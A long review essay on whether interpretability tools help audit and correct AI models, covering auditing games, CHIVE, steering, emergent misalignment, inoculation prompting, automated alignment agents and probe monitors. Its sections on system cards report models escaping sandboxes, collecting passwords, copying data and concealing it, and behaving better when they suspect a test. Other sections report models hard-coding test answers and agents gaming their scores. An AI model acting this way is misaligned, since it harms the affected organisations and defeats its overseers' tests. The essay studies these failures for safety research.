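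The lead of the black-box tools also needs qualifying, because text continuation worked much better on models that had learned their faults from documents. It succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of such models. Its overall rate of 58.0% implies that it succeeded in only about 31% of runs on the rest. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own fault tends to reproduce them when it continues a text, so this tool partly recovers the training data, as some investigators did in the first game. A developer whose model acquired a fault in some other way should not expect the same success.

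The hardest models had learned from conversations and received the stricter training against confessing. On these, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. This result counts against the breeding comparison, under which internal tools should help most where behaviour reveals least. The activations of these models may have held little evidence of the fault, or the agent may have failed to use the evidence that was there.

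### Evidence that the agent did not use

Sheshadri and colleagues found some support for the second explanation. They also tested each tool without the agent, by applying it to a model and having a classifier judge whether the output pointed to the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the agent, a problem the researchers call the *tool-to-agent gap*.

The agent never used the text continuation tool in two-thirds of the runs where the tool handled one prompt at a time. The batch version succeeded largely because it automated the repetitive work.

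In other runs the tool hindered the agent. Models steered towards honesty often claimed faults they did not have, and the agent spent its effort investigating them. Agents with Petri summaries recognised the model that defers to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with chat alone. But they found the model that cares strongly about animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 with chat alone, because they relied on the summaries and asked far fewer questions of their own.

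The agents also sometimes saw the right evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers. Its sparse autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming, which is closely related to the fault, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. They also misread black-box evidence. Petri's summaries of another model explicitly described its growing enthusiasm, and the agents mistook it for sycophancy.

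One model was quietly sceptical of AI regulation. In the easiest version of this model, the agent identified the fault in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features for AI governance. It succeeded in 14 runs with the activation oracle, but in 15 with each of two of the batch black-box tools. No white-box tool helped with the model that favoured Anthropic researchers. The agent found that fault when it had the model write users' messages and many of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic.

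Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. They used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and by late 2026 developers had much stronger ones. The ranking of the tools could therefore change, though better agents will also get more out of plain conversation.

How hard a model tries to hide its fault may matter more than any of these tools. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company but not to conceal the sabotage, and accused neither of two harmless models. The study tested an entire audit, so it does not show what any internal tool contributed.

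### How planted faults differ from natural ones

All these games rely on planted faults, and how researchers plant a fault affects how easy it is to read. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compares 61 models with planted faults using four interpretability techniques. Even among models that showed a fault equally strongly, readability varied widely with the training method and with how the researchers had generated the training data. No training method consistently produced the most readable models across different faults. Mixing in ordinary training data did not reliably make the fault harder to find.

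*How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that, among models with faults in medical question answering, measures of the model's realism correlate with audit results. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a tool's score in an auditing game depends partly on how artificial the fault is.

Planted faults may be too easy to find, particularly with internal tools. Sheshadri and colleagues point to evidence that training on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of a model's activity. An investigator can then look for concepts that are active inside the model but that the conversation doesn't explain. For example, if the concept of Russia is active when a user asks for help with a spreadsheet, that is a strong clue. A fault with many small causes might not produce such a clue.

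### CHIVE, a test on faults that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, collected unplanned behaviour instead. Their procedure, CHIVE, takes most of its prompts from real conversations and samples 30 replies to each. An investigator model, Claude Opus 4.6, flags surprising replies, edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. An independent judge then scores how well these experiments support the explanation of the behaviour.

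In one example, Google's open model Gemma 3 had to explain code containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 replies. After the investigator renamed the inputs `a` and `b`, Gemma misstated it in one of 30. The misleading names had caused the error, and finding this out didn't require looking inside the model. A complete investigation cost between one and two dollars.

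Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into a test of interpretability tools. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if it had changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the difference was at most 15. Some predictors could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. The researchers chose these tools because all three had worked in earlier auditing games.

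The table gives the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma 3. Each score is the chance that the predictor gave a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| What the predictor had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle as well | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
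| Natural language autoencoder as well | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Sparse autoencoder as well | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on reading the transcript, and two made Gemini clearly worse. The result was the same for a second model, Qwen3-8B, and with more or fewer tool calls. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings for each tool overnight, and still found no improvement.

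The tools affected the predictor's answers. With the natural language autoencoder, Claude changed its answer on more than a tenth of the claims, usually to say that the edit would make no difference. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on the false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on the true ones.

One of the losses shows how this happened. Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on the video site Twitch, but the user had not named a channel, so Gemma used "xqc", a name it copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to generating examples of famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor concluded that changing the default setting would have no effect. Without those descriptions, the predictor had noticed that the name appeared nowhere else and had leaned towards the right answer.

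### Features without causes

Karvonen and colleagues attribute the failure to a gap in the tools' outputs, which nearly always mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. They checked 479 true claims and found that the autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link for only three.

Weaker clues were common. The descriptions contained at least one clue supporting the claim for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones, so the clues carried some information. But adding them to the predictions from the transcript raised the score by only 0.001. The Lande-Thompson formula predicts this result for an internal signal that merely repeats what the developer can already observe.

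In terms of the three grades of inside knowledge, the predictor had to answer questions about causes using only tools that read activations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and activation patching because changing the model's internals would come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor had to guess. They leave open whether activations lack the causal information or current tools fail to extract it. Tools that trace connections through the weights might do better.

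The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that current mechanistic tools give investigating agents no clear gains, and calls this an open challenge. It bases this conclusion on the CHIVE result, so it does not independently confirm that result.

CHIVE covers only behaviour that someone can check by editing the prompt and sampling again. In practice, a developer would run that check instead of relying on a prediction. Developers want internal tools for questions that can't be checked this way, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test, and the system cards published with new models use the tools for such questions. The behaviours in CHIVE were also mostly simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in short stories. A more elaborate behaviour, such as deceiving a grader, might have a clearer representation inside the model. Karvonen and colleagues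 still call the lack of uplift on simple cases "not an encouraging sign for harder-to-check behaviors". They would treat causal claims based on a tool's output as only suggestive until the tool passes a test of this kind.

Defenders of these tools often argue that they are good at suggesting explanations, which investigators can then test by other means. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Descriptions of its activations showed that it represented the user as a Russian speaker long before it replied. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

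Karvonen and colleagues doubt that the tool was necessary. They described this behaviour and three others from the same paper to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses at the cause of each. In every case, the published explanation was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. That weakens the defence, although someone still has to find out which guess is right, and the tool had pointed the researchers to a specific one. Karvonen and colleagues also accept that such tools may be useful for scanning many conversations for something odd.

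### Comparison with a stronger reader

More recent work has tried to improve the natural language autoencoder and to measure what it adds. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age group of a blogger, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's author. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. Its activations therefore held information that it could not report when asked. But Claude Opus 4.8, a far stronger model, read only the text and did much better than Qwen3-8B did with either input.

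Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether the descriptions reveal why a model made a mistake. Qwen3-8B saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct answers marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. When the model answered this last question wrongly, the mark might have misled it, or it might have made the error anyway. The descriptions got better at distinguishing these cases early in the tool's training and then stopped improving, and none of their changes to the tool helped much. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances, which would also explain the CHIVE result.

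Bazzani and Mossing got better results when they asked what the model represented at the time. They gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible, and kept the cases in which it made up a record and didn't admit it. Descriptions of its activations at those points included phrases such as "mock license records", while a reader who saw only the finished record might have no reason to doubt it. However, the scores varied too much between training runs to rank versions of the description tool.

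A stronger model is also not always available to read the transcripts. A developer can have Claude Opus 4.8 check the transcripts of a small open model, but the developer of the most capable model has no stronger one to use. In that case, internal tools might add more than they did in these experiments, where the investigator was often the stronger model.

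## Experiments on correcting AI behaviour

Researchers have tried several ways of using a model's internals to correct faults in its behaviour, and most of them reduce the fault. But retraining on better examples also reduces many faults, and sometimes a well-written prompt is enough, so these results alone don't show that looking inside the model speeds up correction. Few studies include a fair test, which would give a behavioural method such as these the same data, computing time and staff time.

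### Steering against prompting

Steering is the simplest way to act on a finding about a model's internals. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared it with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The goal was to make two small models from Google's Gemma 2 family work each concept into answers to unrelated instructions. A judge model gave every answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. *AxBench* also measured how well each method could detect a concept in a text, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

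| Method | Steering score | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (trains a small edit to the activations) | 0.741 | |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model only) | 0.676 | |
| LoRA (trains a small add-on to the weights) | 0.615 | |
| ReFT-r1 (trains one direction to detect and steer) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
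| Probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting steered the models best and took very little work, because another model only had to write an instruction for each concept. It tied with LoReFT on the smaller Gemma model, but on the larger one prompting scored about 1.07 and LoReFT about 0.77. Wu and colleagues count LoReFT as fine-tuning although it works on activations, so even here inside and outside methods are not clearly separated.

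The probe detected concepts about as well as any other method, but adding its direction to the activations barely changed what the model wrote. This fits Naseem's warning that a direction can track a concept without controlling it. The detection scores are also less impressive than they look, because a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

AxBench is a limited test of correction. Many of its concepts are topics, and models learn during training to write about any topic a user requests, whereas a fault is often something a model does despite its instructions. The concepts also came from automatic labels for sparse autoencoder features, and Wu and colleagues admit that shallow labels partly explain the autoencoders' poor results.

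Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, followed up that last point. They relabelled features using tags from Stack Exchange posts, kept the best matches and tuned the steering strength for each one. On several topics, sparse autoencoders then scored about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, though still below prompting. But the LoRA score came from the old concepts, and LoRA might have done better on the new, simpler labels, as prompting did. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to a model and think it is more useful for research than for products.

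### The repair of emergent misalignment

Researchers have a much better internal explanation for *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow fault makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. OpenAI researchers then found that training on bad advice has the same effect. After GPT-4o was trained on wrong answers about car maintenance, they asked it for ten quick ways to make money, and it listed robbing a bank first.

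In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder that had 2.1 million features. They compared each feature's average activity before and after the bad training, steered the model with each of the 1,000 that had risen most, and kept the ten with the strongest effect. Adding one of these made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it made the misaligned versions behave better. The most powerful, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to the speech of morally dubious characters. They suggest that a model learns many characters from its first training texts, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, who also behave badly in other ways.

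This explanation seems to extend beyond GPT-4o. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found related features in four open models. Steering with single features brought misaligned models almost back to their original behaviour.

Yet a developer could have fixed the fault without knowing that the feature existed, by fine-tuning the model on a few good answers. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the misaligned model on ordinary secure code, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned after 35 training steps, with about 120 examples. Fine-tuning it on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, left 0.5% of its answers misaligned.

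The repair was nearly complete, but on a wider range of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model that trained on health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one that trained on secure code.

Wang and colleagues did not compare steering and retraining as remedies using equal resources, but retraining seems to need fewer. Steering required the sparse autoencoder first, and a developer would have to steer every answer. Wang and colleagues also chose steering strengths that could make as many as 10% of answers incoherent.

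The toxic persona feature was more useful as a warning. When the researchers mixed good and bad training examples, misaligned answers appeared only once a quarter of the health advice or three-quarters of the code was bad. The feature became noticeably more active at 5% bad data, when the behavioural test still gave a score of zero. Its activity also rose in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and scored zero on the same test. Other behavioural tests did reveal more deception in that model, so a developer with a broader set of tests would have noticed a problem without examining the model's internals.

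The models' own writing also gave clues to the explanation. After training that rewarded wrong answers, OpenAI's o3-mini sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in its written reasoning. In a rare statement about speed, Wang and colleagues say that sparse autoencoders helped them make progress more quickly. But their comparison was with simpler internal methods, and the progress was in explaining the fault.

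### Preventing a trait during training

Developers can also use internal directions to influence what a model learns in the first place. One example is Anthropic's *persona vectors*, introduced in 2025 and explained in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). An automatic procedure takes a plain description of a trait and finds a direction for it, v, by taking the difference between average activations with and without the trait. Yang and colleagues found their direction for sycophancy in much the same way.

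A developer can monitor this direction while the model runs, or subtract it to suppress the trait. They can also add it during fine-tuning. If h is the activation at the chosen layer, the model trains with h + αv, where α sets the strength, and afterwards runs with h alone. Because the added vector already supplies the trait, training shifts the weights less towards producing it.

*Concept ablation fine-tuning*, also from 2025, removes the direction instead. With v scaled to length 1, each activation becomes

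h − (h · v)v

where h · v measures how far the activation points along v. The model then has to fit the training data without using that concept.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) had the open model Qwen2.5-14B read the same answers twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as careful. Because the answers were the same, any difference in the activations came from the description. Across four unrelated fields, these differences lay largely along the same few directions. When Nadaf removed those directions throughout a fine-tuning run, broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing the same number of random directions had no effect.

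The random control shows that these particular directions matter, but it does not compare the method with a behavioural baseline. The model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data, and a developer who wants neither that behaviour nor the broad one can leave out the data.

Nadaf's other attempts show that knowing the right directions is not enough to fix the fault. Removing the directions from the gradient instead of the activations had no effect. Three attempts to edit them out of the finished weights also failed. After the most precise attempt, about 97% of the structure formed again within the directions Nadaf had cleared.

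*Inoculation prompting* relies on the same idea as adding a persona vector, but uses a written instruction instead. The developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted trait, then removes it after training. Because the instruction already accounts for the bad examples, training puts less pressure on the model to change how it behaves without the instruction. Betley and colleagues found a similar result in one of the first experiments on emergent misalignment. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared when they presented the insecure code as material for a security course. Nadaf did not find this difference in the answers of the much smaller Qwen model.

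Two papers from October 2025 share the title *Inoculation Prompting*. One studies suppressing traits by eliciting them during training. In one experiment, models were trained on insecure code with a prompt that called them malicious and evil. Afterwards, they were not broadly misaligned under ordinary prompts. But they had still learned the trait, which came back easily when the prompt was "You are evil", and to some extent even when the prompt only mentioned writing insecure code.

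The other *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), on instructing models to misbehave during training, includes a small test of selectivity. The training rewarded answers that were both playful and brief, while the prompts asked for brevity. The model became almost as playful as it would have without that request, but hardly any briefer. Nadaf's method removed both the wanted and unwanted lessons, though the two experiments are too different to rank the methods directly.

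Inoculation requires only one extra sentence and no access to the model's internals, so it is an obvious baseline for persona vectors and concept ablation. In their work on sycophancy, Fel and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison than Nadaf did, because they tested their internal penalty against behavioural alternatives.

### Probes in place of an expensive grader

A model's internal signals can also make its answers cheaper to grade. In *Features as Rewards*, a Goodfire study, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to train Google's Gemma 3 12B to correct its own false statements (hallucinations). Checking such statements usually takes a strong model with web search, which is expensive to run on every answer during training.

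The team first had Gemini 2.5 Pro check claims in Gemma's answers to long factual questions. They trained one probe on Gemma's activations to find factual claims and another to predict which ones Gemini would judge false. When the second probe flagged a claim, the team prompted Gemma separately to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes, also trained on Gemini's grades, scored the retraction or correction, and the team trained Gemma on a reward based largely on that score.

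This closely resembles genomic selection, with Gemini's grades as the expensive records. It is prediction, since nobody has to know how Gemma represents doubt.

False statements fell by 58%. Of that reduction, 10 points came from the trained model making fewer false statements to begin with, and 13 came from retractions and corrections that resolved an error. The other 35 came from placing the corrections in the answer while Gemma was still writing it, which improved the rest of the answer.

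The researchers also tested reduced versions of the system. In the full version, Gemma wrote 32 candidate corrections for each flagged claim and the probes were used to choose one. Removing this step made the result only slightly worse. Keeping the corrections out of the text lowered the total reduction to 31%. Gemma with no extra training achieved about the same reduction when the probes monitored it and its corrections went into the text, so roughly half of the effect required no training.

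All these versions kept the probes, so none of them is a behavioural baseline. A text-based monitor that flagged the same claims might also achieve much of the 35-point effect, though it would probably cost more.

Prasad and colleagues came closest to a behavioural comparison when they had the original Gemma write 256 corrections for each error. Using the probes to choose among them succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than using Gemma's own verbal ratings. But the probes had been trained on Gemini's grades and Gemma had not, so it would be fairer to compare the probes with a copy of Gemma fine-tuned on the same grades.

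The clearest advantage is cost. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818, and Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064. But developers commonly avoid such costs by training a separate reward model on a limited number of grades. The team argues that models can exploit the mistakes of such reward models too easily, but its baselines don't include one.

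Training against an internal signal can make the signal less reliable, so Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma. Unlike the genomic predictions in buckwheat, the probes kept their accuracy. They selected good corrections about equally well whether they were run on the trained model's activations or the original's. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that longer training might change that. They also used much the same Gemini grading system to train the probes and to measure the final result. They checked its grades by hand, but any consistent errors could inflate the measured improvement.

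### Automated researchers

Behavioural methods have meanwhile become much faster to try out. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to correct faults in small open models. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on one fault at a time. Each agent read the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and received scores on three to five tests. The agents could not see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

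The agents reduced each of the ten faults, including sycophancy, deception and hallucination, within 48 hours. The improvements carried over to a test the agents had not worked on, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. A full 48-hour search costs about $960 at roughly $4 an hour for each agent, not counting the GPUs.

For comparison, 28 experienced researchers, paid $150 an hour, proposed methods for correcting seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each method. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea. This comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents kept the best of roughly 150 attempts.

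The agents were free to use the models' internals, and did so more for some faults than for others. Of the 1,601 methods they proposed, 24% used steering, but in the main search on sycophancy 74% did. The winning method in that search depended on steering. It trained the model to imitate a copy that had been steered away from sycophancy. The best method against deception used no steering and instead trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gave to a neutral question.

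Chen and colleagues also repeated the sycophancy search with some techniques forbidden, and gave every method the same amount of compute. The methods' resources were therefore closer to equal than in most of the other experiments. The table shows how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the best method closed.

| What the agents could use | Gap closed |
|---|---|
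| Imitation of public example answers | 6.0% |
| Imitation of any answers they could construct | 4.5% |
| The same, plus self-distillation | 18.7% |
| Any technique, including steering | 26.4% |

In self-distillation, the model learns to match a frozen copy of itself. For example, when a question includes the user's opinion, the model might learn to give the answer that the copy gives when the opinion is left out. This method requires no knowledge of the model's internals, and it accounts for most of the improvement.

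Steering was the main addition in the last row, though the agents could also use other techniques, such as preference training. The extra 7.7 percentage points may be due to chance, since each row comes from a single search. In a related experiment, Chen and colleagues found that results varied more between repeated searches under the same conditions than between conditions, where the gaps were as large as nine points. They also did not check these four results on an unseen test. It is also uncertain whether a few extra points matter in practice. For deception, a mid-ranked method did as well as the winner when an auditing agent tested both in open-ended conversations.

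Knowledge of the model's internals also influenced the work on deception, but less directly. The agents' winning method changed only the attention layers, which move information between words, because earlier research had located factual knowledge elsewhere in the network. The best human idea was very similar. The researcher who proposed it cited an experiment in which copying activations from a neutral prompt into a pressured one raised the same model's resistance to pressure from 49% to 86%. This suggested that the model still had the right answer and that training only needed to bring it out. We can't tell from either method how much these findings helped, because a researcher could have reached the same idea by comparing the model's answers with and without pressure.

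The agents also worked on a much stronger model, without using its internals. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and could change only the training examples. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training. The early version had already received some training on how to behave, so only part of the 65% was due to the agent's work.

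Fast iteration carries the same risk as selective breeding, because the agents improve whatever the tests measure. In one trial, they had only one test to guide their work on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in a document. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that test but only 2% on another, and made the result on a third worse. In a longer search on a model with 32 billion parameters, the top version scored more than twice as well as the best acceptable one, but it refused too many harmless requests. Chen and colleagues caught this because they also measured refusals, much as dairy breeders had to record fertility alongside milk yield.

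A monitor also found cheating in 2.4% of the agents' attempts. In the most common form, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance.

Some faults may appear only when a model works on a task for days, and agents cannot try 150 methods in two days if each test takes that long. Chen and colleagues suggest looking for quick measurements that predict the results of slow ones. A signal from inside the model might work, but their experiments did not test one.

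In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn that automated researchers could make many systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, because some alignment research produces results that people cannot easily judge. Chen and colleagues did not test this danger, because people already knew how to measure the ten faults they chose.

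## Reports from deployed AI models and the views of researchers

In the experiments so far, researchers had either planted the fault or had some way to measure the right answer. Developers also study the internals of models they are about to release, when nobody knows what there is to find. Their accounts cover the most capable models, but each is a case history written by the company that sells the model. The most detailed come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with each new model. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a research newsletter, credits the September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with introducing such audits.

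### Does the model know it is being tested?

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. Developers can count how often a model mentions being tested, but the count can be misleading. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic as saying that this model did better than its predecessor on that count but, according to further analysis, could often tell tests from real use without saying so.

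Anthropic's main response has been to find the activations that represent being tested, suppress them while the model runs, and repeat the tests. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes this method in longer audit conversations and in "honeypot" scenarios, which give the model a tempting chance to misbehave. In April 2026 the card for Claude Opus 4.7 reported that suppression increased deceptive behaviour by more than it had in other recent models. Anthropic called this moderately concerning but released the model.

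Suppression is better evidence than a reading of the activations, because testers change the suspected cause and measure the effect. It can also lower a model's suspicion that it is being tested, which is harder to do with a prompt than raising that suspicion. The main weakness is that steering can damage a model in other ways, which might also make it deceive more. Suppressing random directions as a control, as Nadaf did, helps to distinguish the effects of this damage from the effect of lowering suspicion.

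Anthropic reported readings of the activations of Claude Mythos 5.2, which was released in November 2026. (Mythos models are its public Fable models with fewer safeguards.) An investigator used interpretability tools to review each audit transcript, and a judge scored from 1 to 10 how far the model had treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

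The 43% depends on a judgement about causes, and in the CHIVE experiment, tools that read activations did not help with such judgements. Even if the judge was right every time, the figure doesn't measure whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. This is cheema's main objection, because a reader of the card needs to know how far to discount the good results.

An outsider estimated the size of the effect for one task without looking inside the model. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Fable 5.2 a task on which it often cheated, then added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. Cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The result is tentative, as peralice says, and comes from a single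 environment, but it gives the direction and size of the effect, which the 43% figure does not.

### What the model knew when it broke a rule

Developers also use internal readings to judge what a model believed while it misbehaved. The most elaborate example is in the card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026. *Overview*, a summary of the card, reports that early versions of the model escaped from sandboxes (sealed-off test computers), collected passwords, copied data without permission and deliberately covered up what they had done.

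Anthropic's researchers searched for internal states that accompanied this behaviour. They obtained directions for emotions by comparing the model's activations on stories whose characters felt different emotions. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same set of summaries, reports that steering the model towards positive emotions made destructive actions more common, while steering it towards negative emotions made them less common. Like the suppression results, this finding is causal, and few people would have guessed it from the transcripts.

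They were more cautious with a second tool, an earlier copy of the model trained to describe activations in words. Its descriptions can include made-up content, so they relied on a concept only when it appeared consistently in the descriptions at several points in a text. This check protects against random errors, but a tool with a systematic bias would repeat the same mistake at every point.

The final version of Mythos Preview was far less reckless, but this doesn't show that the emotion finding led to the improvement. A company that sees a model escaping from sandboxes will train against that behavior whatever the activations look like. The tools may have helped more directly with monitoring. *Section 4b* describes the card's white-box analyses, and Anthropic used sparse autoencoder features to pick out training transcripts with signs of cheating, deception or test awareness. Such a filter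 could save a lot of time when there are too many transcripts to read, though so could a cheap model that reads the text.

Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to finish a user's task. Anthropic says its interpretability analyses indicate that the model was aware that these actions were transgressive as it took them. If that is right, the model needs different incentives in training rather than clearer instructions. But a developer could learn much the same thing by describing the action to the model in a fresh conversation and asking whether it is allowed.

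Anthropic released Mythos 5 despite this finding. The UK AI Security Institute later reported that the model had gone beyond its instructions in nine of 43 runs of a hacking exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that these actions affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as was standard in its cyber tests, but has since ended that practice.

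### The missing comparison with the transcript

Karvonen and colleagues, who built CHIVE, point out that most case studies in system cards don't report what a careful reader would have concluded from the transcript alone. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether a reading of the activations revealed something new or repeated what the model had already written in its reasoning. Agreement between the activations and the written reasoning has some value, but much less than a discovery. They suggest that future cards state which findings were visible in the text and which came only from interpretability tools.

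They also question what a correct reading means. According to one recent card, a model viewed its bypass of a permission check as a legitimate strategy. This is reassuring only if the model would have held back had it thought the bypass was illegitimate, which the reading doesn't test. Researchers also often take readings after the model has acted, so a representation of deception may be a record of what the model just did rather than a plan it had beforehand.

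Most of the team works at Anthropic, which uses these tools in its own cards, and they still defend them. They reply that the tools provide evidence about internal states that no other method can obtain, and that knowing about such a state can matter even when its effects are uncertain. For example, an investigator who was not looking for concealment would want to know that a tool had described it unprompted. They add that investigators can concentrate on unusually specific or surprising readings, which may be more informative than the average reading in the team's experiment. That seems a fair defence of the tools as a source of leads, but it doesn't show that the leads are better than those from a second reading of the transcript.

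### What changed Anthropic's mind

The clearest changes of judgement in these documents came from observing models' behaviour. In 2026 Anthropic discovered four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests that were supposed to be offline. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found the first three by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some transcripts with internet access, and staff found the fourth incident when they checked those. They then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

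In the card for Mythos 5.1, published that September, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests. The card's white-box analyses take up about four of nearly 50 pages, in a part on the reliability of the alignment assessment. They are meant to help readers decide how far to trust the behavioural results, which is sensible, but this use can't show whether the tools made any fault quicker to fix.

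A company also decides which findings to publish, and it is less likely to report readings that produced nothing useful. Anthropic tried to guard against this by asking Mythos Preview to compare the alignment section of the Opus 4.7 card with the company's internal discussions. The model judged the section a fair summary but noted that the assessment had been done under time pressure. Because Mythos Preview is Anthropic's own product, this check is weaker than an outside review.

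Even with outside access, nobody could compare Anthropic's model with the one it would have built without the tools. Dairy breeders have records from before and after genomic selection, as well as data from breeds that adopted it later. But AI developers change the data, model size and training methods with every release, so even a clear improvement after they began studying models' internals could have many other causes.

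### Probes as cheap monitors

The best-documented practical benefit comes from probes that detect dangerous requests while a model is in use. Having a second language model read every conversation can double the computation required if that model is about as capable as the first. A probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations that the first model has already computed.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes at Google DeepMind to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. They compared the probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the same requests as text and cost more than 10,000 times as much to run. The table shows the share of cyberattack requests that each method missed. The last row shows an overall error rate that also includes false alarms.

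| Type of attack | Simple linear probe | Improved probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Hidden in very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Built up over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Disguised by another model | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Weighted overall error | 6.2% | 2.6% | 2.0% |

The overall error is low because false alarms on ordinary requests count ten times as much as missed attacks. This weighting suits a product whose users are nearly all harmless, but it hides large gaps in attack detection. The improved probe missed twice as many disguised attacks as Gemini did.

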